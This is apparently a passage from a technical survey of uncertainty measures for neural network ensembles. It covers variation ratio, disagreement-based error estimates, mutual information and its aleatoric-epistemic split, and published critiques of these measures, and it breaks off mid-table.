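*Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) tests a variant of the variation ratio for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The variant is the fraction of dropout passes that disagree with the network's ordinary prediction, made with dropout switched off. If the ordinary prediction is class 1 and 90 of 100 dropout passes vote for class 0, the usual variation ratio is 0.1 but the variant is 0.9. Of the five measures compared, this variant and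 the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities worked best.

Adversarial examples usually had a small gap and many departures, while inputs that the network classified correctly usually had a large gap and few departures. Zhang and colleagues then built a search for inputs that fit neither pattern. Against one network, these inputs got past a defence 97.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the usual adversarial examples. A high variation ratio is therefore a useful warning sign for attacks that aren't designed to avoid it.

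### Estimating test error without labels

Disagreement can also help estimate a network's error rate on a whole test set. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. They found that the two networks disagreed on about the same share of unlabelled test inputs as each network got wrong.

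It isn't obvious why this should work, since two networks could easily make the same mistakes. Imagine training a very large number of networks, and take a group of inputs on which 60% of them vote for class 1 and 40% for class 0. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. Now suppose that class 1 is correct for 60% of these inputs. A random network is wrong when it votes for 1 and the label is 0, or the reverse, which again has a probability of 0.48. In general, if $v_c$ is the share of networks that vote for class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of inputs in the group whose correct class is $c$, then

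$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \sum_c v_c^2, \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \sum_c v_c\, q_c$$

The two are equal when $q_c = v_c$ for every class. This condition is a form of calibration for the networks' votes instead of their probabilities. A second network's vote can then replace the correct label when measuring the first network's error rate. Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, which only has to hold on average over the classes, is enough for the whole test set.

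When the votes are not calibrated, the estimate can be badly wrong. If every network votes for class 1 on a group of inputs where class 1 is correct only 70% of the time, the disagreement is zero but the error is 30%. Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as its members disagree more, so the estimate becomes less reliable on the datasets where people most want one.

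## How does mutual information separate ignorance from noise?

Mutual information is the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If the members agree, the difference is zero. If each member is confident but their predictions conflict, the averaged prediction is much less certain than any single member's, and the difference measures how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which member is right.

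Write $p_m$ for the probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Predictive entropy represents total uncertainty, expected entropy the aleatoric part, and mutual information the epistemic part. Shaker and Hüllermeier argue that if we knew which ensemble member was right, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, so the entropy of that member's prediction would be entirely due to noise. Since we don't know which member is right, expected entropy averages over all of them.

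These are the values for the four inputs of the five-member example:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| B (noisy, agreed) | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| C (conflict) | 0.677 | 0.199 | 0.478 |
| D (near the boundary) | 0.6931 | 0.6923 | 0.0008 |

B and C have almost the same total uncertainty, but B's is all noise, while C's comes mostly from disagreement between members. The members split three to two on both C and D, so the vote form of the variation ratio is 0.4 for both. But C's mutual information is about 600 times D's, because the members' predictions for D are all close to 0.5 and differ only in which side of it they fall on.

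Someone who can label only one more input would choose D by predictive entropy, which ranks B second and C third, but C by mutual information, which ranks it far ahead of the others. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be either a 1 or a 7. A good network should be unsure about it, so its predictive entropy is high, and a system that flags high-entropy inputs as attacks would flag this harmless image. Mutual information should stay low, because the members all predict a similar split between 1 and 7.

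### The members' distance from their average

The same quantity has another form, which shows why it can't be negative. Take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each member from the average, and average over the members:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_m(c) \log p_m(c) \;-\; \sum_c \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(c)\right] \log \bar p(c)$$

The first term on the right is minus the expected entropy. The bracket in the second term is $\bar p(c)$, so the second term, including its minus sign, is the predictive entropy. The average divergence is therefore the mutual information, also called the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

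On input C, each of the three members at 0.95 has a divergence of 0.347 from the average of 0.59, and each of the two at 0.05 has a divergence of 0.675. The mean of the five divergences is 0.478, as in the table.

Divergences are never negative, so mutual information can't be negative, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. This fixes the weakness of the measure based on zero-one loss, which was zero whenever the members shared a top class. For the five members that gave 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, mutual information is 0.059, which is small but not zero, so the surgeon in that example would at least see that there is something to find out.

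### What one more label would teach

In information theory, mutual information is how much learning one unknown reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two unknowns are the label and which ensemble member is right.

Suppose the five members are equally plausible on input C, so the entropy over the members is log 5, or 1.609. If the label is 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight of each of the three members at 0.95 from 0.2 to 0.322 and cuts the other two to 0.017 each. The entropy over the members falls to 1.233. If the label is 0, it falls to 0.985. Weighting these entropies by the label probabilities, 0.59 and 0.41, gives 1.131, so observing the label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which member is right by 0.478. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is symmetric. On input B, all members assign the same probability to each label, so observing the label leaves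 all five weights at 0.2.

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposed mutual information for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians call it Lindley's measure, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) reports that they use it widely, for example to design experiments. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) applied it to a learner that chooses its own training data, and points out that the best choice of data under this measure doesn't depend on the loss function of any later decision. This is convenient when the model's purpose isn't yet known, but it can also mean collecting information that is irrelevant to any decision.

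In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues turned the idea into a score for active learning called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The learner computes the mutual information of every unlabelled input and selects the highest-scoring ones for labelling. This is practical because mutual information is symmetric, so the learner can compute it from the entropy of ten class probabilities. Computing the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights before and after each possible label would be infeasible. BALD is the score that Gal and colleagues tested on handwritten digits.

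Depeweg and colleagues (2018) used the split to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Shaker and Hüllermeier note that Depeweg and colleagues developed it for networks that predict numbers, but that the idea also applies to networks that predict classes.

### Mutual information as expected regret

Mutual information is also the ensemble's expected regret under NLL, if one member has the true probabilities and each member is equally likely to be that one. Regret is the amount by which a forecast's expected NLL exceeds the entropy of the true probabilities. The ensemble forecasts the members' average, $\bar p$, so if member $m$ is right, the ensemble's regret is $\mathrm{KL}(p_m \| \bar p)$. The mean of these divergences over the members is the mutual information.

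In this decomposition, predictive entropy is the ensemble's expected NLL. Expected entropy is the part that would remain if the predictor used the true probabilities, and mutual information is the additional NLL due to uncertainty about those probabilities.

No other forecast has a lower expected regret. For any forecast $q$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, q) = I + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

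and the last term is zero only when $q$ equals the average. On input C, someone who followed the majority and forecast 0.95 would have an expected regret of 1.060 instead of 0.478. The majority is probably right, but the forecast is very expensive if it isn't.

The identity depends on the strong assumption that the posterior is right, meaning that the true probabilities are among the hypotheses considered and those hypotheses are weighted correctly. MacKay concedes in his abstract that all his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". The identity can fail when the assumption is false. On input A, all five members give 0.95, so the mutual information is zero, but if the true probability is 0.5, the regret is 0.830.

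Even with a correct posterior, the identity holds only on average. The regret on C is either 0.347 or 0.675, never 0.478, so checking the identity requires many inputs and estimates of their true probabilities. Later sections cover those checks and the argument that mutual information would be the wrong measure of ignorance even with a perfect posterior.

### Computing it

The estimate for one input takes five steps:

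1. Run the input through all $M$ members and keep each member's class probabilities.
2. Average the probabilities class by class.
3. Compute the entropy of the average.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's probabilities and average these entropies.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.

A system that already averages its members' predictions has done most of the computation needed for mutual information. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a version that replaces the equal weights of $1/M$ in steps 2 and 4 with weights based on how well each member fits the training data.

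Step 2 has to average probabilities, not logits. Suppose two classes have equal logits in one member and logits 10 apart in another. Averaging the logits gives a gap of 5 and an entropy of 0.040, but the members' average entropy is 0.347. Subtracting gives −0.307, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative.

### Ceilings and the bias from few members

Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. With $K$ classes it therefore can't exceed $\log K$. With $M$ ensemble members it also can't exceed $\log M$, because the uncertainty about which member is right is at most $\log M$, and learning the label can't remove more than that. For five members the limit is 1.609, however many classes there are. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, $\log K$ is 6.91, but the mutual information for an ensemble of four can't exceed 1.386.

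Smith and Gal observe that attacks on image classifiers push the network towards a confident wrong answer, which lowers the predictive entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it must also be low, and neither measure detects an attack that is successful enough.

A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average. If the members are independent draws from the second-order distribution, the average of their entropies is an unbiased estimate of the true expected entropy. The entropy of their average prediction, which estimates total uncertainty, is too low on average. This is because the averaged probabilities scatter around the true mean, and entropy is concave (it curves downward), so the scatter lowers it. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus expected entropy, so it is underestimated by the same amount on average. With only one member, the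 estimate is always zero.

When the members' probabilities lie close together, the shortfall is about $1/M$ of the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_M\big] \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) I$$

The variance of an average of $M$ draws is $1/M$ of the variance of one draw. For small spreads, both the mutual information and the loss of entropy are proportional to variance, so a mutual information estimate from five members is too low by about a fifth, from ten by a tenth and from fifty by 2%. Multiplying the estimate by $M/(M-1)$ roughly corrects this.

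The rule also works well for large spreads. Suppose that each new member has a 60% chance of giving 0.95 and a 40% chance of giving 0.05, so that the true mutual information is 0.478. The average estimate from ensembles of five would be 0.390, which is 18% too low. In about 9% of these ensembles, all five members would give the same value by chance, and the estimate would be zero, which no correction factor can fix.

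Estimates of mutual information from tables of counts have the opposite bias. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) covers these estimates, which are too high by about $(r-1)(s-1)/2n$ for a table with $r$ rows, $s$ columns and $n$ observations. Drawing labels from each member instead of using its probabilities would introduce this bias. With two classes and ten labels from each of five members, every estimate would be about 0.04 too high. Input B would appear to have some epistemic uncertainty, and D's 0.0008 would be too small to distinguish from the error.

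*ML-PWS* (2025), a method for measuring the mutual information between experimental time series, also has an upward bias, which shrinks as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of samples. It plots estimates for several values of $M$ against $1/M$ and extends the line to $1/M = 0$. The same approach should work for an ensemble by using random subsets of its members, although the line would slope the other way.

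The bias matters less for ranking inputs than for setting a threshold. If every estimate is a fifth too low, the order doesn't change, but a threshold chosen with five ensemble members will trigger too often with fifty.

### Variance as a stand-in

Many researchers skip the entropies and use the variance of the members' probabilities. To see how the two relate, expand $-p \log p$ around the average probability $\bar p_c$ of each class. Its second derivative is $-1/p$, so a member's contribution to the entropy is approximately

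$$-\bar p_c \log \bar p_c \;-\; (1 + \log \bar p_c)(p_{m,c} - \bar p_c) \;-\; \frac{(p_{m,c} - \bar p_c)^2}{2 \bar p_c}$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Subtracting the result from the predictive entropy leaves

$$I \approx \sum_c \frac{\sigma_c^2}{2 \bar p_c}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for class $c$. For two classes this is $\sigma^2 / 2\bar p(1 - \bar p)$. On input D the variance is 0.000384 and the formula gives 0.00077, which matches the exact value. On C it gives 0.402 instead of 0.478, since the members are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate.

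Smith and Gal derived a cruder version to explain why the variance of softmax outputs, which they call a fairly ad hoc measure, does well at detecting adversarial examples. They replace $\log p$ with $p - 1$, which gives the plain sum of the variances without the factor $1/2\bar p_c$. For two classes near 0.5 that factor is about 1, so the two versions agree. Near certainty the factor makes a large difference. With it, a standard deviation of 0.005 around an average of 0.99 gives a mutual information of about 0.0013, roughly 25 times as much as the same standard deviation around 0.5. This makes sense for a measure based on NLL, because the probability of the rarer class triples when that of the more common class falls from 0.995 to 0.985.

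Mutual information and the standard deviation of the members' probabilities can order inputs almost identically. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained networks to predict which proteins bind to a piece of DNA or RNA, and to identify cell types from the activity of their genes. They used ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks trained with variational inference. For each method, they ranked the test cases by both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. At 0.85, the two measures put 92.5% of all pairs of cases in the same order, so someone who only needs a ranking loses little by using the standard deviation.

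Saran and colleagues also tested how many networks an ensemble needs for a stable ranking. On the RNA data, the ranking by standard deviation across five networks had a tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all ten, and the ranking from two networks had a tau of 0.77. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller groups are part of the ten.

Saran and colleagues also simulated DNA data with six classes and swapped half the training labels between two of them. The labels then contain no information about which of the two classes is correct, so the best prediction for either is 50/50. This uncertainty is noise, and ensemble members with enough data should agree on the 50/50 prediction. But mutual information rose on those two classes, and Saran and colleagues think this happened because the networks were fitting the wrong labels. Each network can fit those labels differently, which makes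 the noise appear as disagreement.

### When the outcome is a number

For regression, the usual counterpart is the law of total variance. Each member predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Pooling the members gives a prediction with mean $\bar\mu$ and an average squared outcome equal to the average of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the total variance:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

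Suppose five members estimate the distance to a car, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Three predict 20 metres and two predict 30. The pooled mean is 24 metres, and the total variance is 25 square metres, of which 1 is aleatoric and 24 epistemic. If all five had predicted 24 metres with a standard deviation of 5, the mean and total variance would be the same, but all of the variance would be noise. The first case corresponds to input C and the second to B.

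The same law splits C's variance of 0.242 into 0.048 of noise and 0.194 of disagreement when the class label is coded as 0 or 1. The disagreement term is the quantity that Johnson and colleagues estimated from pairs of labels. It is also the expected regret under the Brier score, just as mutual information is the expected regret under NLL.

Epistemic variance keeps growing as the members' predictions move apart, but mutual information levels off once a single measurement can show which group is right. If the two dissenting members predicted 200 metres instead of 30, the variance would rise from 24 to 7,776. Mutual information would stay at about 0.673, the entropy of a three-to-two split, because one measurement is enough in both cases. The variance is probably more useful for braking, but it depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 and leaves mutual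 information unchanged.

The epistemic variance has the same shortfall of $1/M$, and here it is exact. The aleatoric part is only as accurate as the predicted variances, and Seitzer and colleagues showed that a network trained on Gaussian NLL can include its own errors in those variances as if they were noise.

### What deep ensembles capture

So far we have treated the members as draws from a posterior. But the members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so it isn't obvious why their disagreement should be related to a Bayesian quantity.

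Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, approach this from frequentist statistics, which asks how much a prediction would change if someone collected the training data again. They prove that with $n$ training examples and under standard conditions, the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n} \sum_c \frac{\sigma_c^2}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the true probability of class $c$ and $\sigma_c^2 / n$ is the variance of the fitted model's prediction across repeated samples of data. This is the earlier variance formula with sampling variance in place of the spread between members. They credit MacKay with the version for two classes.

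For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the share of heads in $n$ tosses has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so the formula gives a mutual information of about $1/(2n)$ whatever the coin's bias. With a uniform prior, the exact value falls from 0.040 after 5 heads in 10 tosses to 0.0049 after 50 heads in 100, because more data reduces ignorance about the bias. The noise in the tosses remains, and expected entropy rises from 0.653 to 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a fair coin.

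The bootstrap imitates collecting the training data repeatedly by giving the existing examples random weights and training a new model on each reweighted dataset. Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information computed from these models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. In a small logistic regression, the two values agreed closely.

With neural networks, bootstrapped models differ both in their data and in their seeds. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate accordingly. One part is the average disagreement among networks that share a reweighted dataset but have different seeds. The other is the disagreement that remains between datasets after averaging over the seeds. A deep ensemble can only measure something like the first part. To find out how much it misses, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets and compared them with an ordinary ensemble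 of ten. (For ImageNet they used four of each.)

| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seeds account for most of the disagreement on every dataset, and an ordinary ensemble captures that part well. Based on the first two columns, ensembles recover roughly 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate. The true share may be higher because averaging over only a few seeds leaves some seed noise in the data part. By the small-spread formula, this noise adds about $1/M$ to the first column. On ImageNet, with four seeds, that would be half of the reported 0.50.

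Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of a sound estimate of Bayesian uncertainty. The experiments support the claim that ensembles capture the larger part of the estimate, but the link to Bayesian uncertainty is weaker. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that only one setting of the weights does so. Training would then find that setting from any starting point, and the seed wouldn't matter. In these networks the seed makes most of the difference, so they are far from meeting the proof's conditions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

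They also suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than adding data. A bigger ensemble makes the averaged prediction depend less on the seeds, but it wouldn't lower the measured mutual information, because the new members would disagree as much as the old ones. The measured value would rise slightly, because small ensembles tend to underestimate mutual information.

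## Is mutual information a good measure of ignorance?

Even with a perfect posterior, mutual information might be the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022) accept that the split is mathematically correct but argue that its parts don't behave as measures of noise and ignorance should. Their main examples are beliefs about a coin. The figures below are in bits, as theirs are, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1.

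### Four beliefs about a coin

Each row of the table is a second-order distribution, which here means a belief about the coin's probability of heads.

| Belief about the probability of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, with even odds | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
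| Anything from 0.45 to 0.85, all equally likely | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Wimmer and colleagues list several properties that they think any measure should have. Some are uncontroversial. For example, no kind of uncertainty should be negative, and epistemic uncertainty should be zero for someone who is certain of the coin's bias. Three others cause trouble:

- Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the uniform belief in the first row, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance.
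- It should rise when a belief spreads out around the same average.
- It should stay the same when a belief moves up or down the scale and keeps its shape.

Mutual information lacks the first property. Someone who knows nothing about the coin scores only 0.28, and the split counts most of their uncertainty as noise. Someone who knows the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and could find out which with a single toss, gets the highest possible score, 1.00.

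It also lacks the third. Wimmer and colleagues compare the last two rows, which have the same width, and report epistemic values of 0.04 and 0.08. The 0.08 seems to be a mistake, because direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. But the objection still holds, because shifting the same interval to run from 0.6 to 1 raises the value to 0.068.

Their claim that mutual information lacks the second property seems wrong. Entropy is concave, so spreading a belief around the same average lowers expected entropy. Predictive entropy stays the same, so mutual information rises. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the property.

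The first two properties also conflict, so no measure can have both in their strict form. Suppose each possible coin in the uniform belief is replaced with a two-headed or two-tailed one, and the probability of choosing two-headed equals the original coin's chance of heads. The average stays at 0.5, but the belief spreads out to the two extremes, which gives the second row of the table. If spreading must always raise epistemic uncertainty, the second row has to score higher than the uniform belief in the first row, so the uniform belief can't score highest.

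### Conflict, ignorance and addition

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Mutual information is the average divergence of the hypotheses from their mean. A uniform belief about a coin's bias includes many nearly fair coins, which are close to the mean, so its mutual information is lower than that of a belief split evenly between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, which are as far from the mean as possible.

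They also object to expected entropy as a measure of noise. Suppose a factory makes coins of every bias equally often. Someone who knows this and picks one up should have a uniform belief about its bias, and the expected entropy of 0.72 is the true average noise of the factory's coins. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may report the same uniform belief, but they can conclude only that its noise is between 0 and 1.

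Wimmer and colleagues' last theoretical objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin is fair. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and that it should approach the true value as data accumulate.

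However, the addition is correct when each term is a loss. Someone with the uniform belief forecasts 0.5, which has an expected NLL of 1 bit whatever the coin's bias. That bit is all noise if the coin is fair, all regret if it is two-headed, and 0.47 noise plus 0.53 regret if its probability of heads is 0.9. The two parts add up to 1 for every coin, so their averages over the uniform belief, 0.72 and 0.28, do too. It is a mistake to treat these averages as the noise and regret for the particular coin being tossed.

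### The same objections in trained networks

Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten draws. In the first experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the MNIST digits or the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both uncertainties are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Images and method | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, all data |
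|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ensemble | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Digits, Laplace | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.072 |
| Photographs, ensemble | 0.710 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.071 |
| Photographs, Laplace | 0.636 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 0.028 |

The amount of training data did not change how noisy the photographs were, but the ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell to about a fifteenth of its initial value as the training set grew. With 1% of the data, both methods therefore counted a lot of ignorance about the photographs as noise. The ensemble's epistemic estimate also rose from 0.232 to 0.332 when the training data increased from 1% to 2%.

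Laplace on the digits came closest to the expected pattern, with high epistemic uncertainty that fell as data were added. With 1% of the data, its epistemic estimate was 44 times the ensemble's. Both methods used the same formula and network architecture, so the difference comes from how they produced their members. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the value of mutual information depends on how the posterior is approximated than it is evidence against mutual information itself.

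In the second experiment, Wimmer and colleagues made the data noisier by reducing the images' resolution. At 5% of the original resolution, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate was 0.762 and its epistemic estimate 0.006. The Laplace estimates were almost even, at 0.380 and 0.474 respectively. Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat as the task became harder, so they count the ensemble's low value as a problem. That seems debatable, because an image of a few pixels contains little to learn and the networks had the full training set to learn it from.

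They saw the same pattern in artificial tabular data with two features and four classes. As they moved the classes closer together, the noise estimated by an ensemble of small networks rose, while its epistemic uncertainty was almost zero. Randomly changing up to 75% of the labels had the same effect. Mutual information rose with label noise in Saran and colleagues' DNA data, but the networks here had only one hidden layer of ten units, so they were less able to fit the wrong labels.

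The last experiment used networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. Near-squares should raise aleatoric uncertainty because they lie close to the boundary between the classes. This is roughly what happened with the ensemble, but with Laplace most of the uncertainty was epistemic. On irregular polygons, which the networks had never seen, uncertainty rose with both methods. Nearly all of the increase was epistemic with Laplace, while both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose with the ensemble. Laplace's total uncertainty was also about five times the ensemble's.

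### What ignorance costs

The best defence of mutual information is that it measures how much ignorance adds to expected log loss, as the regret identity implies. Someone with the uniform belief about a coin's bias has an average log loss of 1 bit on the next toss. If they knew the bias, their loss would still average 0.72 bits, because most coins' tosses are uncertain even when the bias is known. Their ignorance therefore adds 0.28 bits. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed also has an expected loss of 1 bit, but would have no loss if they knew which it was, so their ignorance adds the full bit.

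This explains the order of the first two rows in the table, but only for the next toss. After one toss, the person with two hypotheses knows which coin it is and has no further regret. The person with the uniform belief expects to lose another 0.20 bits on the second toss and 0.15 on the third. Their total expected regret reaches 1.03 bits after seven tosses and about 2.7 after a hundred, compared with 1 bit for the person with two hypotheses. So over a long series of tosses, the uniform belief does involve more ignorance, as intuition suggests. The usual measure ranks them the other way because it covers only one label.

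*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) answers the objection that mutual information changes when a belief moves along the probability scale. Log loss penalises the same error in a probability more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 adds 0.03 bits to the expected loss, while forecasting 0.89 when the truth is 0.99 adds 0.12 bits. Someone using log loss should therefore want a measure that changes when the interval moves. With the Brier score, they should instead use the variance of the probabilities, which is 0.0133 for any interval of width 0.4.

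Alamri and colleagues conclude that the properties proposed by Wimmer and colleagues are constraints on the loss. A suitable loss can satisfy the property about moving a belief, but no strictly proper score gives the uniform belief the highest expected regret. Every such score has its own version of entropy, which is strictly concave, so the two-headed-or-two-tailed belief always has a higher expected regret than the uniform one. With the Brier score, their expected regrets are 0.25 and 0.083. Anyone who insists that complete ignorance should get the highest value has to reject expected regret as a measure, whichever of these scores they use.

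Mutual information is a poor measure of how much someone doesn't know, but if the posterior is right, it is a good measure of the extra log loss they expect on the next prediction from not knowing the true probabilities.

### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss someone expects from the action that looks best given their beliefs, so the measure depends on the loss. Squared error gives the variance, NLL gives entropy, and zero-one loss gives the probability form of the variation ratio. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore have good reasons to use different measures if they have different decisions to make.

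They also argue that the usual terms refer to too many things. Researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four quantities:

- the entropy that a model's predictions would have after unlimited training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the test data
- the average entropy of the members' predictions

The uncertainty that remains in a model's predictions after unlimited data can differ a lot from the noise in the labels. If a model is too simple for its task, its predictions will stay uncertain even when the labels contain no noise. And if a hospital buys a network trained elsewhere, the hospital's labels may be noisier than the ones in the training data.

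Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the model's weights, or mutual information. Uncertainty about the weights can be irrelevant to predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its outputs.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty after collecting more data. This requires specifying a loss, a learning method and a rule for choosing which data to collect. The definition works for any learning method, whereas the usual split requires a model with several members and exact Bayesian updating. They recommend estimating the fall for a realistic amount of new data, since nobody has unlimited data.

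On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and it can be far off. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform belief about the bias of a fair coin, and the first toss is heads. The learner's probability of heads becomes 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the mutual information is 0.197 bits. As the learner sees more tosses, the probability will return to 0.5 and the entropy will rise by 0.082 bits to 1 bit, rather than fall by 0.197 bits as estimated.

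Mutual information does better as an estimate of how much the learner will learn about the coin's bias from the next toss. It averages over the next result using the learner's own probabilities, 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, which gives 0.197 bits. With the fair coin's true probabilities, the expected gain is 0.123 bits. The estimate is too high, but it is much closer to this gain than to the long-run change.

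Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same difference in simulations of a fair coin and of draws from a Gaussian, using exact Bayesian updating on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. Mutual information was closer to the short-run gain in knowledge about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy. Both gaps shrank as the data accumulated, because they came from the model's mistaken predictions about future data.

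They also point to Wimmer and colleagues' experiment with photographs. With 1% of the data, the ensemble's total uncertainty was 0.94 and its mutual information was 0.23. With all the data, total uncertainty fell by 0.82, to 0.12. Assuming that all the initial uncertainty would disappear would have forecast this drop much better than mutual information did.

In the active learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, mutual information selected more useful examples than predictive entropy did, even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of long-run gains. They suggest this is because active learning chooses only a few labels at a time, so the short-run gain is what matters. This explanation fits both the simulations and the results, though they don't claim it holds in general. They add that choosing labels by how much information they would give about the predictions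 of interest can work even better.

### Two hypotheses, three answers

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, collects contradictory definitions of epistemic uncertainty. One of its examples is a learner that has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of plausible models. A third group of researchers defines it by how little training data there is near the input, so the answer depends on the data.

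Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the second answer to the properties listed by Wimmer and colleagues, but those properties don't imply it. They require zero uncertainty only when a single hypothesis remains, and the property about spreading requires the two extreme hypotheses to score at least as high as the uniform belief. The first two definitions still conflict.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because its boundary with epistemic uncertainty is unclear. When a model is too simple for its task, some researchers call the error that remains after training on unlimited data aleatoric, because that model can't reduce it. Others call it epistemic, because a better model could. The boundary is even less clear for a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about what the user means is irreducible given the conversation so far, but the answer to one more question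 might remove it.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms, which they find useful for saying roughly what an estimate is for, but they recommend following up with a precise definition and choosing the measure for a particular task, such as deciding when to abstain. This seems right, because the coin examples show that people can agree completely about a learner's beliefs and still disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

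### Other measures of epistemic uncertainty

The table compares some alternatives on the first two beliefs about the coin. In the formulas, $p_m$ is a member's prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over members. The first three measures are in bits. The last two use only the probability of heads.

| Measure | Formula | Any bias equally likely | Two-headed or two-tailed |
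|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | $\mathbb{E}_m\,\mathrm{KL}(p_m \parallel \bar p)$ | 0.28 | 1.00 |
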